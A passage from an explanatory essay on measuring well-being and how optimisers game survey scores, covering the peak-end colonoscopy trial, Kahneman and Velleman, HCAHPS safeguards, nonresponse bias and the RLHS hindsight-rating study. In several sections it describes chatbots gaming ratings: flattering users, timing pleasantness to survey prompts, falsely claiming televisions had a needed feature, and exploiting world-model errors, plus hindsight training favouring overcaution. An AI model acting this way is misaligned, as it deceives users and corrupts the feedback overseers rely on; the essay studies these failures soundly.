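Patients' memories of the procedure improved by half a point, or about 10%. The evidence that this changed their behaviour is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return rates could have been due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The odds of returning were then 41% higher, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%.

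The trial by Redelmeier and colleagues showed that a clinic can raise remembered comfort by half a point without any measurable fall in total pain. It did not show that patients prefer more pain to less, as is sometimes claimed. Average pain multiplied by average length comes to just under 100 in both groups, and the extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' memories tracked average pain fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but length hardly at all, at 0.10, so a hospital that doubled the length of every procedure would see little change in its ratings.

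Whether the gentle ending counts as gaming depends on why the clinic does it. A less unpleasant memory is worth something in itself, and it may save lives if it brings people back for screening. Those are good reasons to offer the gentle ending to a patient who will need another colonoscopy. A clinic paid according to its ratings would do it to everyone, including people who will never need another.

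### Kahneman's case for adding up moments

Results like these led Kahneman to propose a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, starts from "instant utility", meaning how good or bad experience is at a single point in time. Given a dense record of it, a person's happiness over a period is its integral over time,

H = ∫ u(t) dt,

which for readings at equal intervals is proportional to their sum. The reports are subjective, but the rule for combining them is not left to the respondent. An extra minute of pain can then never make an episode better, as it can under the peak-end rule, and Kahneman calls the preferences that result from that rule absurd.

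The sum requires three strong assumptions. The scale has to be evenly spaced, so that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Early and late moments have to count equally. And each moment has to contribute the same amount regardless of what comes before or after it. These assumptions are easy to accept for three minutes of pain, but much less obvious over ten years.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to train as a nurse. She would spend 100 weeks in hard training at an average mood of 5.5, then 500 weeks at 7.0. If she keeps her present job, she can expect 600 weeks at 6.8.

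| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 100 × 5.5 + 500 × 7.0 | 4,050 |
| Don't train | 600 × 6.8 | 4,080 |

The sum is higher if she doesn't train, so an AI careers adviser rewarded for clients' weekly mood would learn to advise against training. It would learn this faster from a short survey, because the trainee is 130 points behind after 100 weeks.

The cut-off date is part of the problem. If her mood stays at 7.0, she makes up the 130 points at 0.2 a week and overtakes the other path after 750 weeks, a little over 14 years from the start. Surveying her again later helps with this. But achievement is a whole-life good that no single moment contains, so even a survey that ran for the rest of her life would count becoming a nurse only through how her weeks felt. If the achievement itself is worth more than 30 points to her, choosing by the sum leads to the wrong decision.

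### Velleman's case against

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) denies that the value of a life is a sum of its moments. He compares two lives with the same good and bad times in opposite orders. One begins in poverty and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and slides into misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better, even though the totals are equal. His argument doesn't need everyone to share that preference. If value were a sum, the preference would be a mistake, and he thinks it is at least reasonable.

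He adds an argument about biographies. After the first chapters, readers know how well the child was doing, but they still think almost everything about the value of the life remains open. If well-being simply accumulated, they would count a happy childhood as fifteen good years already added to the total, and every later disaster would be subtracted from it.

A designer might try to fix the sum by giving later weeks more weight, much as the philosopher Michael Slote proposed. Velleman replies that the connections between events are what matter, and timing only happens to go along with them. A politician who wins office after years of struggle has had those years vindicated. If he instead wins the lottery and retires, his mood might rise by the same amount on the same day, but the struggle was for nothing. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage can lead to a happy later period with the same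 partner, or to a divorce and a happy second marriage. The daily moods can be identical in both cases, but in the first the bad years were a foundation for the later happiness.

Velleman concludes that people have two separate interests, doing well at particular moments and having a good life, and that no formula can calculate how good a life is from scores for its moments. If he is right, adding prompts to an experience-sampling study will not help measure how good participants' lives are.

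### Replies to Velleman

One reply is that people who prefer the rising life may be assuming, without noticing, that the joys of maturity are deeper than those of childhood, which would violate the thought experiment's condition that the totals are equal. Velleman doubts this because people explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, and they don't mention deeper joys. However, evidence of how people explain a preference is weaker than evidence of what causes it.

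Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, still add up well-being across moments, but they count more in each moment. They divide well-being at a moment into a part that depends on that moment alone, a part that depends on the past, and a part that depends on expectations of the future. A scientist who wins a Nobel Prize might be numb with surprise on the day and seldom think about it afterwards, so the prize would barely affect her mood. Hersch and Weltman say that each later moment is nevertheless better for her, because it is a moment in the life of someone whose long work succeeded. They argue that adding up moments in this richer sense leaves out nothing important. They are arguing with philosophers such as Dale Dorsey (2015), who in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* looks for the best explanation of why an upward slope should make a life better. Dorsey holds that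 some elements of well-being belong to many moments and the relations between them, and can't be assigned to any single moment.

This is a real alternative to Velleman in the philosophy of well-being, but it does little for a survey designer. Kahneman adds up how moments feel. Hersch and Weltman also add up moments, but the extra value they assign to the laureate's later ones need not be anything she feels, so a phone survey question about how cheerful she is will not pick it up.

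A book chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, replies that no period of life inherently counts for less than any other, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects experience. If that is true, good experience sampling misses nothing of value, as long as the questions are broad enough to pick up pride and regret as well as cheerfulness. The question is therefore whether something can make a person's life go better without ever affecting how it feels. Many people think it can, for instance when a parent's child does well after the parent has lost touch.

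A designer doesn't have to settle this. By 2018 Kahneman himself had reconsidered how much weight remembered happiness deserves, and most people governed by an objective that penalizes every hard apprenticeship will think it is wrong. For an episode that is over within an hour, such as a medical procedure or a commute, whole-life goods are rarely at stake and the sum of moments is a good guide. The longer the period, and the more the programme concerns education, work or family, the less a designer should rely on that sum.

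### How an optimiser would game each format

Survey prompts are easiest to game when they come at predictable times. Suppose a care home can afford three hours of music and outings in a twelve-hour day. Residents feel 8 out of 10 during those hours and 5 the rest of the time, so the true average is 5.75. If the prompts always come at 10, 2 and 6 o'clock, the manager can move the activities to those times and score 8 without adding any. A fixed hour can mislead even when nobody is gaming the survey. *Stress Detection Using Experience Sampling* gives the example of people whom researchers observe only at nine o'clock at work, when one may look relaxed and another stressed for reasons particular to that hour.

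Random prompts bring the expected score back to 5.75 whatever the timetable, provided staff can't predict them. If everyone gets exactly one prompt in each four-hour window, all at the same moment, staff can stop the music once the phones have buzzed and save the rest for the next window. It is safer to draw each resident's times separately and to let some windows contain two prompts and others none. A chatbot that runs on the same phone is a harder problem, because it may be able to detect the prompt and become more pleasant just before the user answers.

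| Format | Cheap way to raise the score | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Bunch pleasant events around prompts, or make bad moments hard to report | Separate random times for each person, and a later question about missed prompts |
| Day reconstruction | Make the day before the interview a good one | Interview on a random day, without warning |
| Rating of a finished experience | Add a high point and a gentle ending, and let mild discomfort drag on | Record feelings in some episodes and add them up over a fixed time |
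| Life satisfaction | Persuade people to think better of the same life | Collect momentary scores as well |

Even when prompts arrive at random times, an employer can control where people are able to answer them. If a warehouse bans phones on the floor but allows them in the break room, workers will answer only during breaks. Asking workers in the evening about the prompts they missed recovers some of the lost moments, but relies on memory again. Similarly, if a hospital's prompts stop at 10 at night, the hospital can move noisy cleaning and blood tests to the small hours, and the score will reflect only the tiredness left by mid-morning.

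A gentle ending can also game day reconstruction, one episode at a time. A nurse who is kind for the last five minutes of a three-hour wait may improve the patient's rating of the whole wait, and weighting episodes by length then magnifies the error. Splitting long episodes into shorter ones reduces this error.

When people rate a finished experience, they give little weight to how long it lasted. This duration neglect gives an organisation a reason to economise on the wrong things. Shortening a queue from two hours to one costs money and barely changes how people remember it, while a friendly goodbye is cheap and improves the memory. A manager who tries several changes and keeps whatever raises the rating will end up with long queues and friendly goodbyes, even without knowing any psychology.

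### Opinions about a life

A life satisfaction question has no final moment that someone could make more pleasant to raise the score. It is also the only format here that asks about life as a whole, and the answers contain some information about the whole-life goods that momentary scores leave out. The trainee nurse knows what she has given up and what she hopes to get for it, which outsiders don't know and a mood diary doesn't record. If she says in her tenth week that she is satisfied with her life despite feeling dreadful, a government or careers adviser should take that seriously.

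Her answer is still her opinion on the day, and a few questions about politics can shift it, as they did in Gallup's interviews, without any change in her achievements or her marriage. The opinion can also be wrong about the facts, as when a researcher is proud of a result that later turns out to be an error. And on Velleman's view, part of the truth isn't available yet, because later events will decide whether this year's struggles were an investment or a waste. He cites the story of Solon, who refused to call King Croesus happy before knowing how his life would end.

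An optimiser can raise a person's opinion of his life without improving the life itself. Suppose a chatbot helps a man who has lost his business to see the failure as a lesson. Velleman thinks that learning from a misfortune can redeem it, so if the man did learn something and uses it, his life has gone better and his higher rating is correct. If the lesson is a comforting invention, only his opinion has improved. He would give the same answer from 0 to 10 in either case. Developers who train a model on that answer would therefore reward it equally for both, and comforting inventions are easier to produce.

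Global evaluations are therefore better evidence about whole-life goods than momentary scores are, but they do not measure those goods. They suit questions about schooling, careers and national policy, where adding up momentary scores leaves out too much. They are a poor choice for pain relief or residential care, where how people feel from hour to hour is most of what matters and a pleasant last day can influence the overall rating.

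### Using both

Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines for developers of AI that responds to emotion, recommends pairing occasional questions about life satisfaction with more frequent questions about present feelings. It places user satisfaction in the lowest of its three tiers of measures, noting that people can be satisfied with tobacco. Under its strictest standard, developers of high-risk products with more than a million daily users should track at least four measures in at least 10,000 randomly chosen users every day and publish the anonymised results. Two of the measures should come from the top tier, which includes present emotions. Such a sample costs a large company little, but the guidelines are voluntary.

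A simple rule for a pair of scores is to pay for a rise in one only if the other doesn't fall. In the worked example with pain readings, remembered pain improves while total pain gets worse, so the clinic earns nothing for the two extra minutes. The nursing course would also earn nothing, at least for the first two years, because the trainees' mood drops. No formula can distinguish these cases using only the scores. Somebody has to look at what the programme did and decide whether the people in it would accept the bad weeks for what came later.

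Asking about both moments and life as a whole does not catch methods that raise both scores. Flattery is pleasant when the prompt arrives, and it also improves people's opinion of how their lives are going.

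## Draw respondents at random and have an independent body ask them

Even a well-chosen question gives a misleading score if the optimiser picks who answers it. The usual remedy is a "random, independent survey", a phrase that covers four safeguards against different errors.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of people | Inviting only those who are likely to be happy | Differences between people who reply and people who don't |
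| Random timing | Arranging a treat just before the question | Lasting false impressions |
| Random wording or question order | Picking the version that gives the highest score | Anything that every version leaves out |
| Independent surveyor | Coaching people, watching them answer or changing the data | Errors that respondents make themselves |

A survey can have any one of these safeguards without the others. A hospital might choose patients by lottery but send its own nurse to question them, while an independent firm might interview whoever agrees to stop in the lobby. A chatbot's thumbs-up button offers very little protection because users decide whether to press it, they do so straight after a reply, and the developer counts the clicks.

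Random question order revealed the 0.6-rung drop that followed political questions in Gallup's interviews, but it doesn't make anyone's answer more accurate. If a survey body always gives each version to half the sample, the average is about 0.3 rungs too low every year. Comparisons between years are then correct only if the effect stays the same size, which Deaton and Stone's results make doubtful.

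### A survey that affects what hospitals earn

HCAHPS is a survey of people who have recently stayed in an American hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, uses the results to help set what it pays hospitals. The questions mostly concern care, such as how often nurses were courteous, so the survey measures a service rather than well-being. It is still a useful model because CMS has to protect the scores from hospitals that have money at stake. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), more than 6,300 patients complete the survey every day, and the scores published in April 2026 cover 4,349 hospitals.

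CMS tied hospital payments to HCAHPS in two stages, according to its *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024). From July 2007, most general hospitals had to take part and publish their results to receive their full annual payment increase. From October 2012, the scores themselves affected payment.

The survey works like this:

1. The hospital sends a survey firm, which CMS calls a vendor, a list of the patients it has discharged.
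2. The vendor removes people who are not eligible, such as children, psychiatric patients and anyone who did not stay overnight. It also removes some groups that CMS excludes, including prisoners and patients who went on to a nursing home or hospice.
3. It draws a random sample of the remaining patients every month.
4. It first contacts them between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave hospital, by post, phone or email.
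5. It follows up for at most 49 days and sends the answers to CMS without patients' names. CMS adjusts the scores and publishes them.

Frey and Gallus feared that a government would exclude groups such as prisoners and the mentally ill to improve a happiness index. Here the exclusions are the same for every hospital, so no hospital can choose them to raise its own score. But the score doesn't measure how the excluded patients fare.

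CMS wants at least 300 completed questionnaires per hospital per year and tells vendors to aim for 335. In its worked example, 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest reply, so 0.83 × 0.26, or about 21.6%, of discharged patients complete the survey. The vendor therefore has to sample 335 / 0.216, or about 1,551, people a year, or 129 a month. It must survey the whole sample even after it has 300 replies, so it can't stop early while the score is high.

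With 300 replies, CMS expects a reliability of at least 0.80. Reliability plays the same role as r in the formula for Goodhart's law. At 0.80, if a hospital scores 10 points above average, its patients' typical answers are probably about 8 points above average, and the other 2 points are luck. That is reliable enough for comparing hospitals, but CMS does not endorse using the scores to compare wards or individual nurses, where the samples are usually much smaller.

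### Fixed questions and adjusted scores

CMS's *HCAHPS Phone Script (English)* fixes the wording and order of the 32 questions instead of randomising them. A hospital can add up to 12 questions of its own, but only at the end, where they can't influence the official answers. Question order may still affect the scores, but no hospital can exploit this by rearranging the questionnaire.

The 48-hour wait lets patients leave the ward before anyone questions them, and the 42-day limit means they answer while they still remember their stay. The survey vendor PRC describes an earlier version of the phone rules, which required interviewers to call each patient on different days and at different times of day, over more than a week. This helps reach people who work or sleep at unusual hours.

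Hospitals may choose how their patients receive the survey. In the second quarter of 2025, 44% used post alone, 42% used email followed by post, and 10% used only the phone. People answer differently depending on the method, so without an adjustment a hospital could raise its score by switching to whichever method gives the highest ratings. CMS measures these differences in experiments, most recently in 2021, and adjusts every hospital's score for them.

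CMS also adjusts scores for differences between patients, including age, education, language, type of treatment and how soon they replied compared with the hospital's other patients. A maternity hospital then gains no advantage from having younger patients. But CMS adjusts for patients' ratings of their own general health too, and a designer of a well-being objective should be wary of copying this. If healthier people give hospitals higher ratings, the adjustment lowers the score of a hospital whose patients feel healthy, even if they feel healthy because the hospital treated them well.

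The choice of summary figure also affects what a hospital gains from improving. When CMS began to pay by score, it used the "top-box" result, which for many questions is the share of patients who answer "always". In a sample report in the training slides, 81% of patients say nurses always treated them with courtesy and respect, 13% say usually, and 6% say sometimes or never. The hospital could move all of that 6% up to "usually" without raising its top-box score. To raise that score, it would do better to concentrate on patients who are already nearly satisfied.

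### Keeping hospitals away from the answers

CMS forbids hospitals from offering incentives or saying anything intended to influence the results. A hospital may put up posters about the survey and encourage patients to take part, but it may not show them the questionnaire before they leave. Staff who treat patients must not be able to find out who replied, which protects patients who may need care from the same people again.

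The rule against influence depends partly on the hospital's motive. CMS's guidance, reproduced in Fields Research's *Roles and Responsibilities*, generally permits activities meant to provide care or promote patients' well-being, but treats activities differently if they are "primarily intended to influence" patients. An inspector can't easily tell whether a nurse who asks every hour if a patient needs anything is only giving good care or is also preparing the patient for a survey question about how quickly staff responded.

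Eighteen approved vendors carry out 99.98% of the surveys, and 18 hospitals survey their own patients. CMS visits vendors and looks for odd patterns in the data. Its training slides include an invented example in which a hospital's response rate jumps from 29% to 100% in a month. If a vendor or hospital breaks the data-collection rules, CMS can attach a footnote to the published score.

CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) sets out the current rules, which cover patients discharged since 1 July 2026 and leave the questionnaire unchanged. Vendors that use email must send test invitations to their own staff at least once a quarter, and vendors must include CMS's project team in their mailings if the team asks. These tests can confirm that the survey goes out correctly but can't rule out someone altering the replies.

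### The pain questions

HCAHPS used to include questions about how well staff had managed patients' pain. In November 2016, CMS announced that these questions would stop affecting payment from the 2018 fiscal year. In January 2018 it replaced them with questions about how staff communicated about pain, which it removed in October 2019.

American doctors had worried that the original questions rewarded generous prescribing of opioids. A patient who leaves hospital with a large supply of strong painkillers may truthfully report good pain control a few weeks later and still become dependent on them. Random sampling and an honest vendor would ensure that the patient's answer was recorded accurately, and the hospital would earn more for it. Neither safeguard can correct for a harm that the questions omit.

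Removing the questions also has a drawback. A hospital no longer directly loses points for leaving patients in unnecessary pain, though patients may still give it a lower overall rating.

### Do hospitals still game the survey?

Hospitals try to raise their scores. *Improving HCAHPS*, a guide from the consulting firm Huron, suggests ways to improve the score on each of the survey's measures. For nurses' communication, it recommends regular visits to patients' rooms. It presents the ratings as an opportunity, noting that only 213 of 3,466 rated hospitals had five stars.

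None of this is evidence of cheating. Regular visits may well improve patients' stays, and a hospital that communicates better deserves a higher score for communication. But a manager who follows such a guide will spend time on what the survey covers, and perhaps less on what it leaves out. Nobody seems to have measured how much of any hospital's score increase under the current rules comes from better care rather than coaching or selective effort. The rules make crude falsification harder, but their existence doesn't show how often hospitals get round them.

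### What household surveys revealed in Africa

The evidence is better on what happens when an outside survey can check figures that bring in money. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared African governments' official statistics with independent household surveys. The official figures came from schools and clinics, which could gain from reporting high numbers, whereas the surveys asked families, who had no such incentive.

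Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports that, across 46 surveys in 21 countries, school enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points (about a third) more in the official data than in the surveys. This bias did not appear outside Africa. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* adds that official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries.

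The timing suggests that money was a cause. When parents paid school fees, a head teacher gained nothing by reporting pupils who didn't exist. Once governments abolished fees and paid schools a grant per pupil, each extra name on the register brought the school more money. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 points before the change and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

Sandefur and Glassman found a similar problem with vaccines. In 2000 the GAVI Alliance, which funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments a fixed payment for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. GAVI based the payments on the governments' own reports. Across 41 African countries, the policy inflated official coverage rates by about 5%.

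*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) casts some doubt on the vaccine result. The study matched 71 national surveys with official figures for 2009 to 2013. Official coverage exceeded survey coverage by a median of 27 points for the vaccine tied to payments and by 26 to 30 points for the others. If payments had caused the exaggeration, the gap should have been larger for the vaccine tied to them.

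This weakens the case that money explains most of the gap, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A 5% exaggeration would be hard to detect next to a gap of 27 points, and clinics that inflate one count might inflate the rest to match. The surveys also have errors, because Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations recorded on a card, and families lose cards. The school evidence is stronger because the gap widened after the funding rule changed.

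Sandefur and Glassman think governments misled donors about vaccines, but schools misled governments about enrolment. An independent statistical office that only added up the school registers would have published the same inflated totals. The independent body therefore has to collect the original data itself.

In HCAHPS, the vendor draws its sample from the hospital's list of discharged patients. If the hospital leaves out patients who complained, random sampling won't correct the omission. CMS therefore teaches vendors to track how many patients each file contains. In one of its examples, a hospital sends a file with 30 patients and three days later an updated one with 27, and the vendor has to find out why. It would be safer for the survey body to take names directly from insurance claims, because a hospital that leaves a patient out of its claims doesn't get paid for the treatment.

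### An index body as independent as a central bank

Frey and Gallus's list of possible manipulations shows how much power lies with whoever runs the survey. They propose taking that power away from the government by making the organisation that constructs a national happiness index as independent as the central bank in Germany or Switzerland. When they wrote in 2013, such organisations were closely attached to governments, sometimes to the prime minister's office. In other countries the statistical office did the job, and it often came under heavy pressure to publish convenient figures.

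The comparison with a central bank is attractive because a government facing an election would like both cheaper credit and a happier-looking population, even if both cause trouble later. To be independent in practice, the survey body would need a secure budget, the right to choose its own questions, and leaders whom ministers can't dismiss over a bad result. Besides an independent body, Frey and Gallus want free media, competing parties and decentralised government.

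Frey later helped test whether independence protects economic statistics from manipulation. In *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024) used satellite images of lights at night to predict each country's GDP, the value of everything its economy produces. They treated the gap between predicted and official GDP as a sign of possible manipulation and looked for country characteristics associated with that gap. The data covered 195 countries from 2013 to 2019, but ratings of the statistical office's independence were available only for Africa.

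Among African countries whose official GDP was higher than the lights predicted, those with more independent statistical offices did not exaggerate less. The estimated effect was close to zero and slightly in the direction of more exaggeration. Among countries that seemed to under-report GDP, independence went with smaller gaps. The main result for this group could have been due to chance, but a second way of measuring the lights gave a clearer one. Briviba and colleagues had expected a stronger effect and describe their evidence in favour of independence as limited.

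This is a weak test of the proposal. The main comparison with independence ratings used just 110 yearly observations for over-reporting and 51 for under-reporting, many from the same countries in different years. The ratings are coarse and may be unreliable. A country can also look too rich for the amount of light it emits because of what its economy produces, though the researchers tried to allow for this. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a law declaring the office independent will make its figures honest.

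Briviba and colleagues also found that official GDP exceeded the prediction by more in decentralised countries. They suggest that decentralisation gives more people a reason and an opportunity to adjust the numbers. Decentralisation may make citizens more satisfied, as Frey and Gallus argue, but it may also make reports of their satisfaction less trustworthy if regional offices collect the answers and regional budgets depend on them.

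### Outside surveys of regret

Online platforms usually survey their own users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that outsiders also survey users about regret. If many people regret the time they spend on a platform, or say they lose control over that time, the platform is failing to serve their long-term preferences. Outsiders can use such a survey to check a company's claim that it optimises for those preferences.

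Regret is worth asking about because ratings of single videos tend to miss it. The institute considers users' settings the best evidence of what they want in the long run, but only a fraction of people change them. Surveys also reach only a small share of users, so platforms may have to predict everyone else's answers from the responses they get. An outside survey can measure regret across the whole platform without those predictions.

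The outside surveyor still needs a way to find users. A list from the company has the same weakness as a hospital's discharge list, and it may leave out people who quit in disgust. The surveyor can instead contact a random sample of the population and ask which platforms they use or used to use. This costs more, because if one adult in ten has used the platform, finding 1,000 users takes about 10,000 interviews.

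### The people who don't reply

Random invitations don't produce a random set of answers. Suppose 60% of a town's residents would rate their lives 7.0 and the other 40% would rate theirs 4.5. The true average is 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 6.0. The survey body invites 100 people at random. Half of those invited from the happier group reply, but only a quarter of those from the less happy group do.

| | Replies at 7.0 | Replies at 4.5 | Response rate | Score |
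|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies | 60 | 40 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Half and a quarter reply | 30 | 10 | 40% | 6.375 |
| More reminders to the happier group | 45 | 10 | 55% | 6.55 |
| More reminders to the less happy group | 30 | 20 | 50% | 6.0 |

The score is 0.375 too high even though the invitations were perfectly random and everyone who replied was honest. Inviting 10,000 people instead of 100 would give the same 6.375 with greater confidence. The general formula for this error is

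error = Cov(p, y) / p̄,

where p is a person's chance of replying, y is the answer they would give, and p̄ is the average chance of replying. Here it is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. The error disappears if people's chance of replying has nothing to do with how happy they are, however few of them reply.

A high response rate is therefore a poor target. In the third row of the table, extra reminders to happy people raise the response rate from 40% to 55% but increase the error. A vendor whose contract rewards a high response rate might do this unintentionally, because happy people may be easier to persuade. A better approach is to give everyone the same number of reminders and direct any extra effort to the groups that reply least. PRC reports that the 2021 HCAHPS experiment collected significantly more replies from under-represented groups when it kept the survey open for an extra week, from day 43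 to day 49.

Weighting can also help. If the less happy group consists of people with a long-term illness, and medical records show who they are, the survey body can count each of their replies twice. The 10 replies then count as 20, and the average returns to 6.0. This works only if the ill people who reply resemble those who don't. The survey body can't make the same correction for everyone who is too unhappy to reply, because no register lists them all.

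HCAHPS's response rate of 26% leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a survey with that response rate has an average of 7 on a 0 to 10 scale, the true average could be as low as 1.8, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered 0, or as high as 9.2, if they would all have answered 10. The true average is very unlikely to be near either end, but the survey body can't narrow the range by inviting people at random. It needs some information about the people who didn't reply.

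Like any steady error, this error does less harm to comparisons between years, but an optimiser can keep its score rising by making unhappy people slightly less likely to reply each year. A clinic could, for instance, fail to update the addresses of its worst-treated patients so that they are hard to contact.

### How many people to ask

Even with no bias, a small sample may be too noisy to reward. A common rule of thumb for the number of replies needed in each of two groups is

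n = 16 σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary between people, and δ is the difference the survey needs to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 2 points and a government wants to detect a change of 0.1, it needs 16 × 4 / 0.01 = 6,400 replies per group. With a 26% response rate, it has to invite almost 25,000 people for each.

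| Difference to detect | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6,400 |
| 0.2 points | 1,600 |
| 0.5 points | 256 |
| 1 point | 64 |

A hospital with 300 replies a year could detect only changes of about half a point or more on such a question. If the government paid a bonus for every rise of at least 0.1, more than a quarter of hospitals where nothing had changed would earn it by luck. Each would probably then wrongly credit the bonus to whatever it had tried that year.

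A large chatbot company can easily collect 12,800 replies to compare two versions of a model, but if it tests 100 new versions that are all as good as the old one, two or three will probably look significantly better by chance. The company should test the winner on a fresh sample before releasing it. A fresh sample would not remove bias, because the 0.375 from the town's missing replies would appear again.

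### Who can replace the surveyor

Hospitals hire their own HCAHPS vendors, and CMS lets them change vendor at the start of any quarter. A vendor that wants to keep its clients therefore has some reason to care whether they like their scores, even though it must follow CMS's rules and CMS would punish it for altering the scores.

Scores can drift upwards even if every vendor is honest. One firm's interviewers may be friendlier, or another's may follow up reluctant patients less persistently, and such small differences can persist despite rules about scripts and timing. If hospitals try several vendors and keep the one that gives them the highest scores, vendors whose errors raise scores will win more business.

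CMS could collect a fee from every hospital and assign survey vendors by lot for several years at a time, so that hospitals still pay for the surveys but no longer choose who conducts them. The same arrangement would suit AI developers, who could pay into a common fund that hires survey firms to question their users. It works less well for a national happiness index, because the government that would run the lottery is also the one trying to raise the score. Frey and Gallus therefore look to constitutional rules, though somebody still has to appoint the index body's leaders and approve its budget.

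Independence also can't protect a score from sincere mistakes. A patient who inflates a rating because a nurse is watching may be more candid with a stranger on the phone, but a person flattered by a chatbot isn't hiding a lower opinion of it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering replies more highly even though researchers, not the chatbot's maker, were asking. If a chatbot has spent a month assuring a man that the quarrel with his sister is all her fault, he will sincerely tell an independent interviewer that its advice is excellent.

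## Ask again after the consequences are known

When people rate advice as soon as they get it, their ratings partly depend on how they expect it to turn out. The man whose chatbot blames his sister for their quarrel doesn't yet know what harm following its advice will do. A follow-up survey after he has lived with the consequences can remove errors caused by raised hopes, which random sampling and an honest interviewer don't correct. But with a longer delay, more respondents drop out and the rest have more time to change their standards.

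### How raised hopes earn a high rating

Suppose a shopper needs a television with a particular feature, and the set she is looking at has a 40% chance of having it. She will rate the shop's chatbot 5 if the television turns out to suit her and 1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot tells her the true chance and she rates it on the spot by what she expects, she gives it 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%, she gives it 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so exaggerating raises its immediate rating by two points. If many such shoppers rate the chatbot after unpacking their televisions, the average is 2.6 whether or not the chatbot exaggerated.

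Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined chats with Anthropic's model Claude that had the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their judgement. These chats got a thumbs-up more often than chats in general. Ratings were lower when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, and users expressed regret in many of those chats. Most users never go back to change their rating, so a developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks will miss much of the regret.

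### Training on hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters what happened before they give their rating. They define a user's utility as a sum of rewards over time,

U = Σ γᵗ r(t),

where r(t) is how good things are for the user at time t and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less. The difference between an immediate and a delayed rating then comes down to whose picture of the world the expected utility rests on:

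- foresight value = the average of U over the situations the user believes they may be in after the conversation
- hindsight value = the average of U over the situations that a separate world model considers likely

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user believes. If the world model, a program that predicts what will happen next, never sees the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better choice.

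In the shopping version of the method, training works like this:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their specifications, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares two chatbots' service and picks the better one, and training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

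A large language model acted as the rater and supplied the outcomes, so no people took part in the training. Each task used 10,000 comparisons. Liang and colleagues scored the true utility of each choice as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $500 when the cheapest suitable set costs $400 scores 0.8.

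With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution she needed, when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and the chatbot told her that none of the televisions met her requirement.

### The study with 200 shoppers

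Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked a randomly assigned chatbot for information and decided whether to buy. After rating the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

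| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good, with the one that misled people slightly ahead. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility among users of the honest chatbot but not among users of the misleading one, so honest advice also made the immediate ratings more informative.

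Participants shopped for televisions they never owned, and the outcomes were simulated, so the study did not measure well-being. A single fact also determined whether each purchase was a success, and advice about a career or a marriage can rarely be judged that way. The man with the chatbot cannot find out how his sister would have responded to an apology. If she stops calling, he may take her silence as proof that the chatbot was right about her.

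Ratings given in hindsight can also favour excessive caution. Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so those the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase never learned that it was good. The same could happen with a careers chatbot that discourages people from applying for jobs they would have got, since they wouldn't know about the missed offers when they gave their follow-up ratings.

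Simulated outcomes are themselves a proxy for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, because what it tells the user doesn't affect them. However, it can learn to exploit existing errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that nearly everyone who quits a job to start a business will thrive, a careers chatbot can get high hindsight ratings by telling people to quit. Outcomes reported by real people avoid this problem but take much longer to collect.

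### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

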